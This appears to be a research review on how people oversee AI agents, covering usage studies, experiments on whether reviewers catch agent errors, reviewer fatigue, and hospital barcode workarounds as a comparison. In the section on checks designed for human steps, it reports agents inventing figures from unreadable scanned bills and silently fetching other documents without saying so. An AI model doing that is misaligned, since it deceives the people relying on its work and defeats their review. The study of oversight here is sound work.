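Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through AI events in and around Berkeley, an online course, and social media. For the interviews, they started with companies in their own professional network and worked outwards. This produced a small convenience sample. Even if the 60 systems had been a random sample, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and the 74% figure about 15. Pan and colleagues recommend treating the results as qualitative evidence rather than as estimates of how common each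 practice is.

A bigger problem is that the study does not measure harm or errors that checks missed, so its data can't be used to tell a nominal check from a careful one.

The main results also leave out agents that companies tried and abandoned. The closest comparison adds prototypes, research systems and retired agents, which raises the number of answers about steps from 60 to 89. Longer runs are more common in this larger group. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that teams tighten control as they move towards deployment. That may be right, but the comparison rests on only 29 extra systems, and nobody followed the same agent from prototype to production. Agents with long runs may tend to fail before they are deployed, or they may simply have been newer, and many of them may have gone into production the following year without their runs getting shorter.

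Finally, the study didn't measure how standardized the work was before the agent arrived. Pan and colleagues write that the predefined workflows reflect teams adapting existing business processes, which would support the idea that agents follow earlier standardization. But a team can also standardize work so that an agent can do it. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) describes a logistics company that receives over 100,000 repair invoices a year by email, fax and phone. The company had 750 invoice templates, most of them repetitive, and had to clean them up before AI could do the work.

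Standardization can also come after people start using an agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Users can save instructions for a recurring task as a "skill" that the agent follows each time, and some skills come with the product. The share of weekly users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% at the start of March 2026 to 26.6% in June. So when a survey finds an agent in a standardized workflow, the standardization may predate the agent by decades, or people may have introduced it because of the agent.

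### Step counts in 2026

Pan and colleagues' interviewees mostly used 2025 models that are now well out of date. The best newer figures come from AI companies' own records of how people use their coding agents.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Each instruction from a user set off about ten actions on average. The average was over 100 in about 2% of sessions and over 500 in about one in 2,300. These figures measure something different from the limit of ten steps that most of Pan and colleagues' respondents reported. That limit was on how many steps an agent could take before it needed input, whereas Anthropic counted how many it took, which may be few for a small job even if the agent has no limit.

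The same study suggests that people step in mainly to decide what the agent should do. Users made about 70% of the decisions about planning but only 20% of those about execution, such as which files to change. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction for users whom Anthropic's classifier rated as experts, compared with about five for novices. More knowledgeable users, who are presumably better at spotting mistakes, therefore let the agent work for longer between instructions.

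Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy found a similar change as users gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop. Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

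Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but an interruption isn't necessarily a caught error. Users interrupted most often to supply missing context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among Anthropic's business customers, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high because the classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic uses these findings to argue against rules that would make people approve every action, though such rules would also slow down the agents it sells.

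In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 52.3% of respondents checked the result after the agent finished and 50.5% set limits before it started, but only 30.8% reviewed its work step by step. Some respondents did more than one of these. Checks before and after a run seem more common than checks during it, as one would expect if firms drop intermediate checks to save labour.

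Counting steps per agent also doesn't show how people divide their attention among agents. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. Among OpenAI's own staff, 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point during one week in June. If each agent stops every ten steps, someone supervising five agents has five times as many stops to handle as someone supervising one. A survey of step counts would show the agents as equally closely supervised in both cases, but with five agents each stop may get a fifth of the attention.

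### Does standardized work suit agents?

In *One year of agentic AI*, Yee, Chui and colleagues (2025) at McKinsey draw on more than 50 agent projects that the firm led. They argue that agents may add more complexity and uncertainty than value in highly standardized, predictable work, such as taking on new investors or preparing regulatory disclosures. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so ordinary software is often more reliable when fixed rules determine the answer. They see more value in using agents for variable work, such as extracting and checking complex financial information.

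McKinsey sells this kind of project, and the article ends with an address for requesting a demo, so the firm has an interest in telling clients that agents are worthwhile in complicated work that has to be redesigned. Its advice to use simpler tools elsewhere is a bit more credible because it steers some clients away from agents. But Yee and colleagues don't report how many projects succeeded in each kind of work, so readers can't verify the pattern from the article.

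The disagreement with Pan and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because the two groups are describing different things. When Pan and colleagues call a workflow structured, they mean that the team fixed the order of the steps. When Yee and colleagues call work standardized, they mean that the content is predictable too. Both could be right if agents do best in steps with fixed boundaries and variable content. Four of the published cases can serve as a rough test:

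| Case | What is fixed | What varies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance approval (Pan and colleagues) | The order of the steps | The patient's coverage and medical needs |
| Code migration (Pan and colleagues) | The tests and the merge at the end | The route to working code |
| Repair invoices (Pereira and colleagues) | The templates and the system that receives the data | The format and wording of each invoice |
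| Legal analysis (Yee and colleagues) | The signed document at the end | The claims, the evidence and the law |

All four fit, but this isn't a demanding test. Almost any job has a beginning and an end, so a fixed boundary is easy to find once an agent is already at work. Interactive coding fits less well, because users of Claude Code interrupt whenever they see a reason to, not at a moment fixed in advance. A proper test would require classifying jobs by their boundaries and content before any agents were deployed, then seeing which jobs got agents.

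The pattern also doesn't imply that a person is involved at the boundary of a task. A food delivery company told Pereira and colleagues that an agent handles 90 to 95% of order complaints without human involvement. These complaints fit the pattern because each has a clear start and finish, while the details vary.

Yee and colleagues' own examples keep many checks even in variable work. At the legal-services provider, lawyers approve the claims and dollar amounts that the agents extract, and a licensed person signs the final document. When accuracy suddenly dropped on new cases, the team used a log of every step to trace the problem to poor data from some users. The log thus served as a checkpoint for irregular work. The team then made the work more regular by giving formatting guidelines to the people who supply the documents.

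### Samples that leave out the unsupervised cases

Pereira and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of ways to involve people, sorting 51 deployments by type of oversight. The median productivity gain was 71% where AI handled at least 80% of the work alone and people saw only exceptions or a sample. It was 30% where a person approved every output. This doesn't show that approving everything wastes effort because, as Pereira and colleagues point out, companies tend to use the lighter arrangement for high-volume work where they can recover from mistakes, and keep full approval for regulated or high-stakes work.

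All 51 deployments were also successes, because Pereira and colleagues included only systems that had delivered measurable business value. A company that dropped its checks and then had to withdraw the agent would not be in the sample. But business value doesn't require accurate work. At the logistics company, the system was 85% accurate, and the president told his team that 80% was "perfect for us" because it freed up staff. If the 85% refers to whole invoices, the system got at least 15,000 a year wrong, and the case study doesn't report how many of those errors anyone caught.

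*AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) has a selection problem that bears even more directly on oversight. It mapped the evidence on 29 medical agents and found early deployments concentrated in administrative work, such as scheduling and billing. This pattern can't show whether agents need orderly work with people watching, because the study included only agents that achieved their goals through "automated, discrete, and auditable steps" under human oversight. It would have left out an agent that worked well without such steps, as well as one that harmed patients because it lacked them.

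Xu and colleagues attribute the weak evidence behind most entries to the youth of the field, not to selective sampling. They rate 20 of the 29 agents at the lowest of four levels, meaning no peer-reviewed evaluation exists, and the other nine one level higher. The youth of the field may well explain those ratings, but it has no bearing on the entry rule. Anthropic's study of 400,000 coding sessions has a milder version of the same problem. It covers only interactive sessions, which excludes the automated runs that make up a substantial share of use and are most likely to have nobody watching.

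Even within the map, "human oversight" covers very different amounts of checking. Cohere Health, one of the companies listed, processes more than 12 million insurance approval requests a year and reports approving 90% of them automatically. By those figures, it approves more than ten million requests a year without a person deciding on them. Xu and colleagues say the figures need an independent audit.

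## Experiments on whether reviewers catch agents' errors

Researchers can give reviewers cases with known answers and count the errors they miss. Two large experiments from 2026 use such cases, but they test only the agents and make assumptions about the reviewers. The experiments with real reviewers are much smaller.

### Choosing how much work to review

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for deciding how much of an agent's work people should check. They work at Scale AI, which sells AI agents to businesses.

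Their test case is the auditing of hospital records. An agent receives a patient's record and a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record, applies a clinical standard and answers "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", along with a percentage for its own confidence. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on the same 750 cases, all of which have reference answers. Their method, READY, then takes three steps for each system:

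1. It splits the cases at random into two halves of 375. On one half, it tries out different confidence thresholds. If the agent's confidence reaches the threshold, its answer stands, and if not, the case goes to a clinician.
2. It chooses the threshold that sends the fewest cases to clinicians while reaching the target reliability plus a margin of five percentage points.
3. It applies that threshold, unchanged, to the other half. The policy passes only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability is at or above the target.

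Reliability here means the share of cases that end with a correct answer:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

In this formula, c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that the agent got right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

The main result is that two systems with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of human review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To pass at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong.

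On the second half of the cases, Sonnet 5's policy sent 111 to a clinician and kept 264. The published figures imply that the agent was right in 221 of those 264. READY assumes that clinicians get 90% of their cases right, so the 111 cases sent to them add 99.9 correct answers and bring reliability to 85.6%. The policy passed easily, but nobody reviewed the agent's 43 wrong answers. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives about 50 unreviewed wrong answers.

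Both policies far exceeded the 76% target, so their review shares are only roughly comparable. They overshot partly because of the five-point margin, which guards against thresholds that did well on the first half by luck. Across all the targets Chatrath and colleagues tried, 95% of policies passed with the margin and only 46% passed without it. Agents also tend to state their confidence in round numbers, so the threshold can only move in jumps. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five different confidence values, and its only passing policy sent every case to a clinician.

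The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that clinicians get 90% of the escalated cases right. No clinicians reviewed these cases, and the results depend heavily on the figure. If clinicians got only 80% right, they would have to review 68.8% of GPT-5.4's cases instead of 39.2%. The assumption also treats all reviewed cases as equally hard, but the cases an agent is least sure about may be hard for clinicians too. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

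An agent can also reach a correct answer through a faulty investigation. In about 22% of all runs, the agent's audit process had a serious defect. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to 70%.

### Why final checks are easier to test

Chatrath and colleagues ran each agent once, saved the results and replayed them under 31 different targets, which gave 496 policies for the 16 systems. They could reuse the results because the check in READY comes after the agent has finished, so changing the threshold changes who sees the answer but not how the agent reached it.

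Replaying saved runs can't test a check in the middle of a task. To decide whether a patient's kidneys were injured, the agent first has to establish the patient's normal level of creatinine, a substance in the blood that indicates kidney function. If a clinician corrects that level, the agent may then look up different test results and reach a different answer, but the saved run contains only what it did with the wrong level. To test such a check, researchers have to run the agent again with a reviewer in place, or simulate both. Chatrath and colleagues describe how their method would extend to these checks but leave the large-scale tests to future work.

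This gap is likely to matter most for irregular work, because its overseers may have to step in at moments nobody can specify beforehand. Researchers will presumably find evidence first for checks at the end of a task, because those are easier to study, so a lack of evidence for mid-task checks is a poor reason to think they don't work.

### When an AI verifier gives full marks

Many companies use a second AI model to check the work of the first. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) examine when a company that tolerates errors in at most 5% of released answers can release work checked this way without human review.

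The experiment used 8,495 questions about financial reports, such as how fast a division's service sales grew in the year when its product sales were highest. One model, GPT-5.4 mini, answered each question. A stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each answer from 0 to 1 and gave feedback, and the first model then revised its answer, for ten rounds in total. Accuracy rose from 54% in the first round to 78% in the second and 89% in the tenth. Because 11% of the answers were still wrong after ten rounds, releasing all of them would break the 5% limit.

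An obvious remedy is to release an answer only when the verifier has given high scores several times in a row. On 1,000 questions set aside for testing, this went wrong in two ways:

| Score required | Rounds in a row | Share of questions released | Errors among released answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 3 | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| 1.00 | 3 | 1.3% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 5 | 0.1% | 0% |

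The rules with lower thresholds released too many errors. A verifier can give a high score to an answer that uses the wrong year, and repeating the check adds little if the verifier makes the same mistake each time. The rules that required three perfect scores in a row were safe, but so few answers met them that people would still have had to do nearly all the work.

Cho and Sun instead have experts mark a sample of the answers each candidate rule would release. For each rule, they calculate the probability of seeing so few errors if the rule's true error rate were 5%. They approve the rule only if this probability is very low, after correcting for testing 30 rules, and then choose the approved rule that releases the most answers. If no rule passes, people do everything. The procedure has at most a 10% chance of choosing a rule whose true error rate is above 5%.

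With 1,000 marked answers, it approved nothing in 27 of 30 repetitions. With 5,000, it nearly always chose the rule that releases the first answer to get a perfect score within ten rounds. This rule released answers to 250 of the 1,000 test questions, and three of those answers were wrong.

The winning rule also relies only on the verifier's score and is simpler than the rules that failed. Cho and Sun's comparison included only rules that required three or five high scores in a row, which makes simple rules look worse than they are. Without the marked answers, the company couldn't have known that it could trust a single perfect score but not a score of 0.95.

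The procedure requires experts to mark many answers. At a release rate of about 24%, the company would have to process some 21,000 further questions before the AI had released as many answers as the experts had marked. On a set of harder questions, the procedure approved no rule at the 5% limit even with 800 marked answers. The marks in this study came from the benchmark's answer key, not from experts. Cho and Sun corrected the key with grading software, an AI assistant and their own reading of the reports, so the study doesn't measure how often real experts would mark a wrong answer as right.

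Both methods assume that future cases will resemble the tested ones. This gives companies a reason, unrelated to handoffs, to prefer standardized work. A company that gets the same kind of question thousands of times can measure the error rate and set a threshold, but there is no stable error rate to measure if every case is different.

### What human reviewers notice

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies. Each had 12 reviewers, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and shows the user a list of its steps with screenshots.

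In the first study, participants supervised an agent on three tasks at the same time. Together, they got one of nine attempts to order a pizza wrong, and five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes. The third task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but said they were "just gonna trust it".

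The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. A flowchart displayed the agent's steps, a short text cited evidence for the answer, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. They saw each design with different tasks and made only about 23 judgments of wrong answers per design, so the ranking could be due to chance or to the tasks. Their explanations are more informative than the ranking. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

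For the third study, the researchers built the specification into a new interface and tested it against the old one with 12 new participants. Each participant judged four answers per interface, two of them wrong. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the old interface and 77.1% with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the gain came from wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one. Participants caught errors faster with the new interface (230 seconds instead of 271), but they were also more confident when they missed one (4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale).

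The participants thus missed 46% of the errors, far more than the 10% assumed in the earlier calculation of missed errors in an AI chain. They had some advantages over ordinary reviewers, since they knew they were being tested and could redo the task in a browser, but they had about five minutes per task and no special expertise. Clinicians auditing records might do much better. But if clinicians got 75% of their cases right, about the same as these participants, Sonnet 5's policy at the 76% target would still pass and GPT-5.4's would fail.

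*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating what makes reviewers notice an error. Its 36 participants did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes code with a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, and sometimes code that visibly failed the checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the defects that had passed the checks and remained highly confident, either because they ran only generic checks or because they misread evidence of the defect.

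In all three conditions, the agent handed finished code to a person who could accept or reject it, but whether people caught the error depended on whether something drew their attention to it. This is good evidence that a fixed handoff isn't enough to ensure that people catch errors, at least when programmers work alone on short tasks. It also suggests that some human review consists largely of reacting to software warnings.

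A record of what an agent did may help reviewers catch errors that trigger no warning. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of agents reviewed finished runs that contained errors, some in the user's prompt and some made by the agent. A tool turned each run into a diagram of its operations and the data that passed between them. Participants understood the runs better and detected more errors with the diagram than without it, and they succeeded mainly when they compared several kinds of evidence.

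This seems to conflict with the poor result for flowcharts, but the two studies used different tasks and compared the diagram with different alternatives. In the flowchart study, participants also always had the full list of steps. Perhaps a diagram is better than little information about the process but worse than a list of what could be wrong. If Wu and colleagues' result holds in real workplaces, an agent could work in an irregular order and still leave something orderly for a person to inspect afterwards.

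### Checks designed for human steps

When an agent takes over a job, the checks already in place were designed for the way people do it. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared how people and agents do the same tasks. They hired three professionals for each of 16 office tasks, such as analysing data or designing a logo, and gave the same tasks to four agents. Software then divided the 48 human and 64 agent recordings into steps and matched them.

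People and agents shared 83% of their broad steps, nearly always in the same order, so a check between "collect the data" and "write the report" would still fit. Their detailed steps differed more. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, including slides and logos. Their detailed steps matched 34.9% of the steps taken by people who also used programs, but only 7.1% of the steps taken by people who didn't.

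People do a lot of checking without calling it that. Someone who types figures from a bill into a spreadsheet sees each figure as it goes in. Wang and colleagues found that proficient workers frequently verified intermediate results, and that people went back to their instructions during long tasks. If an agent produces the whole spreadsheet with one program, people lose these informal checks and have only the formal checkpoint at the end.

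Agents also made different kinds of mistakes than people do. One agent couldn't read the figures in scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and delivered a tidy spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another had trouble with the company reports it was given and looked for other versions online without saying so. A reviewer used to human work might look for typing errors but not check whether the agent had read the bills at all. Summaries of an agent's steps may not help either. Wang and colleagues' software often described what an agent had done by just repeating the instruction. For example, it repeated an instruction to extract data from receipts, although the agent had invented the data.

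These agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models can probably read a scanned bill. The difference in working methods may outlast these mistakes, because writing a program is often the faster way to do the job.

### Does frequent review wear reviewers down?

All these experiments lasted a few hours at most, but people who review agents for a living do it every day. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that daily reviewing makes them worse at it ("oversight degrades the overseer").

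The argument is that agents produce more material than anyone can read and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. Routine decisions encourage quick, habitual thinking, which favours accepting whatever the system proposes. Reviewers also no longer do the underlying work, so they lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, since the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. The paper adds a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward agents for output that is easy to approve.

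If this is right, standardization both helps and hinders review. A fixed handoff gives the reviewer a regular place to check, but a regular stream of similar forms also turns approval into a habit.

The evidence for inattention is stronger than the evidence for lasting decline. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, which they attributed to fatigue and time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, users couldn't tell from the prompt what the action would do. For instance, approving a command to run a script authorizes anything the script contains. The reports cover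 only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often review works, and even a well-rested reviewer couldn't judge an action from an uninformative prompt.

The position paper's evidence for lasting decline comes mainly from older research on automation, studies of chatbots and users' own accounts. One of its sources found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that a clerk who approves invoices will miss more errors next year. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), whose participants reviewed AI-graded tests only briefly, recommends following reviewers for longer because real oversight happens over repeated sessions.

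The position paper considers three objections:

- **People will adapt**, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The experienced Claude Code users who approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often could be an example of adaptation, although nobody knows whether they catch more errors.
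- **Better tools and explanations will solve the problem.** The paper agrees that they are necessary, but replies that tired people don't read explanations carefully and may trust the system more because of them. The third Magentic-UI study supports this reply, since the new interface raised confidence without increasing the number of errors caught. Wu and colleagues' diagrams are evidence on the other side.
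- **Better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary.** The paper replies that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on the preferences of worn-out reviewers could make matters worse. Until agents stop making serious mistakes altogether, improvement also makes the remaining ones rarer, and Bainbridge's argument implies that people will be worse at catching them.

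The paper proposes remedies including regular breaks, rotation between tasks, practice without AI, and having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. It also recommends planting errors to check whether a reviewer's detection rate falls over time, but warns that employers could misuse such monitoring to rate their staff.

Reviewers also catch more errors when they have time to check more. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this with an AI model that reviewed drafts based on company accounts. The model caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup per draft, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. People may behave differently, but if a company cuts the time per case, its reviewers will probably catch fewer errors.

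### The missing experiment

No known experiment varies how standardized the work is and measures how many errors reviewers catch. The closest experiments vary other things. Wu and colleagues varied how they showed reviewers an agent's finished run. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used the same 18 actions by a personal assistant in every condition and varied which ones needed a person's approval. Dissanayake and colleagues varied how visible the errors were.

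A direct test could have the same agent process the same supplier invoices in two ways. In the standardized version, the agent would follow fixed steps and complete a set form before each payment. In the irregular version, it would choose its own order, write to colleagues when it needed information, and pay once it judged the invoice correct. Within each version, half of the reviewers would have to approve or reject each payment before it was made, and the other half could step in whenever they wanted. Comparing the four groups would let researchers separate the effect of standardizing the work from the effect of requiring approval.

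The researchers would plant errors in the documents rather than in the agent's output, so that the same errors could arise whatever route the agent took. They would have to record which errors reached a reviewer, because the agent might catch some itself. Some errors should be easy to verify, such as a wrong total, and others should require context, such as an invoice the company has already paid under another number. All groups would need the same review time per invoice. The agent would have to run live, since replaying a recorded run can't capture what happens after a reviewer steps in.

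The main outcome would be the share of errors that reviewers stop before payment, along with the number of correct payments they hold up by mistake. Measuring both in the first week and again after two months would test for fatigue. Standardization might change how many errors the agent makes, so researchers would have to count those separately, for example by auditing a sample of finished cases.

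Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. It would need about 170 planted errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of errors caught. In practice it would need more, because one reviewer's judgments tend to resemble each other. The third Magentic-UI study had 24 wrong answers per interface.

If fixed handoffs make review work, the group with both standardized steps and compulsory approval should catch clearly more wrong totals and duplicate payments than the other three groups. If ease of verification matters more, all four groups should catch most of the wrong totals and miss many of the duplicate payments.

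## Fixed safety checks in hospital work

Nobody has yet run that experiment on AI agents, but hospitals have spent more than twenty years adding compulsory software checks to work that is full of exceptions. Although most of this software isn't AI, it provides the longest record of what people do when a fixed check doesn't fit the situation, such as when a patient is asleep, has lost a wristband or needs a drug before anyone has entered the order.

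### How a barcode check works

Mistakes in giving a drug are harder to stop than mistakes in prescribing or dispensing it, because hardly anyone is left to notice them. Many hospitals therefore have nurses scan barcodes at the bedside. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck et al., 2008) describes the procedure in seven steps. The nurse scans her badge, fetches the drugs, and compares their labels with the patient's electronic medication record. She then scans the barcode on the drug, scans the patient's wristband, gives the drug, and records that she gave it. If the drug, the patient and the prescription don't match, the software raises an alert. She can correct the mistake, or override the alert and enter a reason.

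Scanning is meant to confirm five "rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. The wristband identifies the patient, and the barcode on the package identifies the drug and its strength. But the software can't detect the drug going into the patient, so it relies on what the nurse records.

The nurse's check before giving a drug has everything a checkpoint needs. The nurse pauses before the drug can do harm and compares the labelled package and the patient's wristband with the prescription, and the software logs who did what.

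### Fifteen workarounds and 31 causes

Koppel and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of logs from four of the hospitals, covering over 300,000 doses. They found 15 kinds of workaround. Seven omit a step, one changes the order of steps, and seven replace a step with something unauthorized.

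Staff fixed spare copies of patients' barcoded wristbands to computer carts, doorjambs, supply rooms and clipboards, and some nurses wore a set on their sleeves. A nurse could then pass the software's check by scanning a copy, without going near the patient. If she then took the tablets to the wrong bed, the log would still show a correct match.

Many of the 31 causes were mundane. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and some carts were too big for the patient's room, so the alarm went off in the corridor where the nurse couldn't see it. Some barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by a sticker reminding staff to scan them. In other cases the check conflicted with good care, such as when scanning would have meant waking a patient or delaying an urgent drug.

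Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of doses. In about three quarters of these overrides, the only stated reason was that the barcode wouldn't scan, which doesn't distinguish a torn label from a broken scanner. But in a later year at the same four hospitals, 23,828 alerts, nearly four for every 1,000 scans, apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient. That is about 2,000 a month, compared with roughly 38,000 overrides of drug and patient scans in the month that Koppel and colleagues analysed. A manager looking for dangerous overrides would have had to read through many harmless ones.

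Koppel and colleagues listed errors that the workarounds could cause, but they didn't measure how often each workaround occurred or whether it harmed anyone.

### Workarounds and errors in four Dutch hospitals

*Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017) is the protocol for a Dutch study that set out to measure both. The study used disguised observation, in which trained pharmacy students accompanied nurses on their rounds and the nurses believed the students were there to monitor drug distribution. After each round, the researchers compared what the nurse had done with the prescriptions, to find errors, and with the ward's written procedure, to find workarounds.

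*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) reports workarounds in 66% of 5,793 doses. The researchers had assumed 8% when they calculated their sample size. A later paper on the same data gives 63%. In the most common kind of workaround, the nurse scanned nothing.

Doses given with a workaround had about three times the odds of an error as doses given without one (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, if 5% of doses without a workaround had an error, an odds ratio of 3.06 would mean that about 14% of doses with a workaround had one.

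This doesn't prove that the workarounds caused the errors. A nurse in a hurry may both skip the scan and forget a tablet. Omissions, where the patient never got a prescribed drug, made up 78% of the errors. A scanner compares the drug in the nurse's hand with the prescription, so it can't detect a drug she never picks up. Scanning is best suited to catching drugs that nobody ordered, which made up only 8% of the errors, and wrong doses, which made up 6%.

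Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, used the same observations to look for risk factors. Their counts give the shares in this table, and the odds ratios are adjusted for the other factors they measured:

| Circumstance | Share of doses with a workaround | Adjusted odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
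| Up to five patients per nurse | 45% | (comparison group) |
| Six or more patients per nurse | 85% | 5.6 |
| Round from 6 to 10 a.m. | 54% | (comparison group) |
| Round from 6 to 10 p.m. | 94% | 3.6 |
| Drug taken by mouth | 62% | (comparison group) |
| Drug given another way | 67% | 1.3 |
| Digestive and metabolic drugs | 58% | (comparison group) |
| Rarely used kinds of drug | 66% | 1.5 |

The Dutch data suggest that a fixed check can fail in quite regular work if the person doing it has too little time. Nurses worked around the check for 62% of ordinary oral drugs. The odds of a workaround were higher for unusual drugs, but that difference was small compared with the one for workload, so a poor fit between the drug and the check was probably not the main cause. Nurses' experience and the share of drugs that came with a barcode made no clear difference.

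The workload figure needs some caution because the average number of patients per nurse was four and five in two of the hospitals and six and seven in the other two. Comparing "up to five" with "six or more" may therefore largely mean comparing two hospitals with two others that had different software and rules. Drug type is also a crude measure of irregularity. The table counts a common tablet for a patient without a wristband as an ordinary case, yet 28% of the workarounds concerned scanning the patient, typically because there was no wristband to scan.

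### How a correct-looking record goes wrong

The Dutch protocol also lists what each hospital told nurses to do when a patient was away or asleep. Two hospitals told the nurse to withhold the drug and write a note, and the third had no written rule. The fourth required the nurse to leave the drug at the bedside, register it as given, and check at 2 a.m. Leaving the drug and registering it as given would have counted as a workaround at the first two hospitals but was correct procedure at the fourth, even though the record might not be true for hours, if ever.

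Partial doses lead to the same problem. Koppel and colleagues give the example of a syringe that holds 10 mg of morphine when the doctor has ordered 4 mg. The nurse scans the syringe and gives 4 mg, but the software records 10 mg unless she takes extra steps to correct it. The danger is that a doctor, or an AI agent that reads the record, later concludes that 10 mg barely helped and recommends more.

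In both examples, the software still requires a scan and an entry when the check no longer fits the case, and the nurse supplies them because the work can't continue otherwise. She makes the actual decision, about whether this is the right patient or how much morphine to draw up, where the software can't record it. The completed record then looks more reliable than an empty one, although it is less accurate.

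Adding a second checker doesn't necessarily help. Many hospitals require another nurse to confirm high-risk drugs, but Koppel and colleagues found that some of these nurses confirmed them without looking at the drug, so the check was nominal despite having two signatures.

The timing of a check can also change without anyone changing the rule. Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries. In one workaround they found, nurses gave drugs, kept the empty vials and scanned them later. The record may still be complete and accurate, but the review checkpoint has become an audit checkpoint, because any alert comes after the patient has received the drug.

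Overrides are easier to audit than copied wristbands, because an override leaves a record and a reason. A ward with few overrides may be following the procedure, or its nurses may be scanning copied barcodes. Kuitunen and colleagues also report that comparing wards and nurses on how well they used the system was a barrier to its proper use. This is probably because a nurse can improve her figures by scanning a copied barcode on a doorjamb instead of the patient's wristband.

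Lichtner and Dowding argue in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* that some workarounds are reasonable and even prevent errors. They propose asking whether a workaround disables the check meant to catch the error, which seems a better test than whether it breaks a rule. A nurse who types in the number from a smudged label still ties the record to the package in her hand, but one who scans a copy of the wristband in the corridor loses the link to the patient that the scan exists to provide.

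### Evidence that standardization helps

Despite all this, barcode checks seem to prevent many errors. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) compared units of one academic medical centre before and after it introduced barcodes together with an electronic medication record. Across 14,041 observed doses, errors other than bad timing fell from 11.5% to 6.8% of doses, and those that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Mistakes in copying out orders fell from 6.1% of orders to zero.

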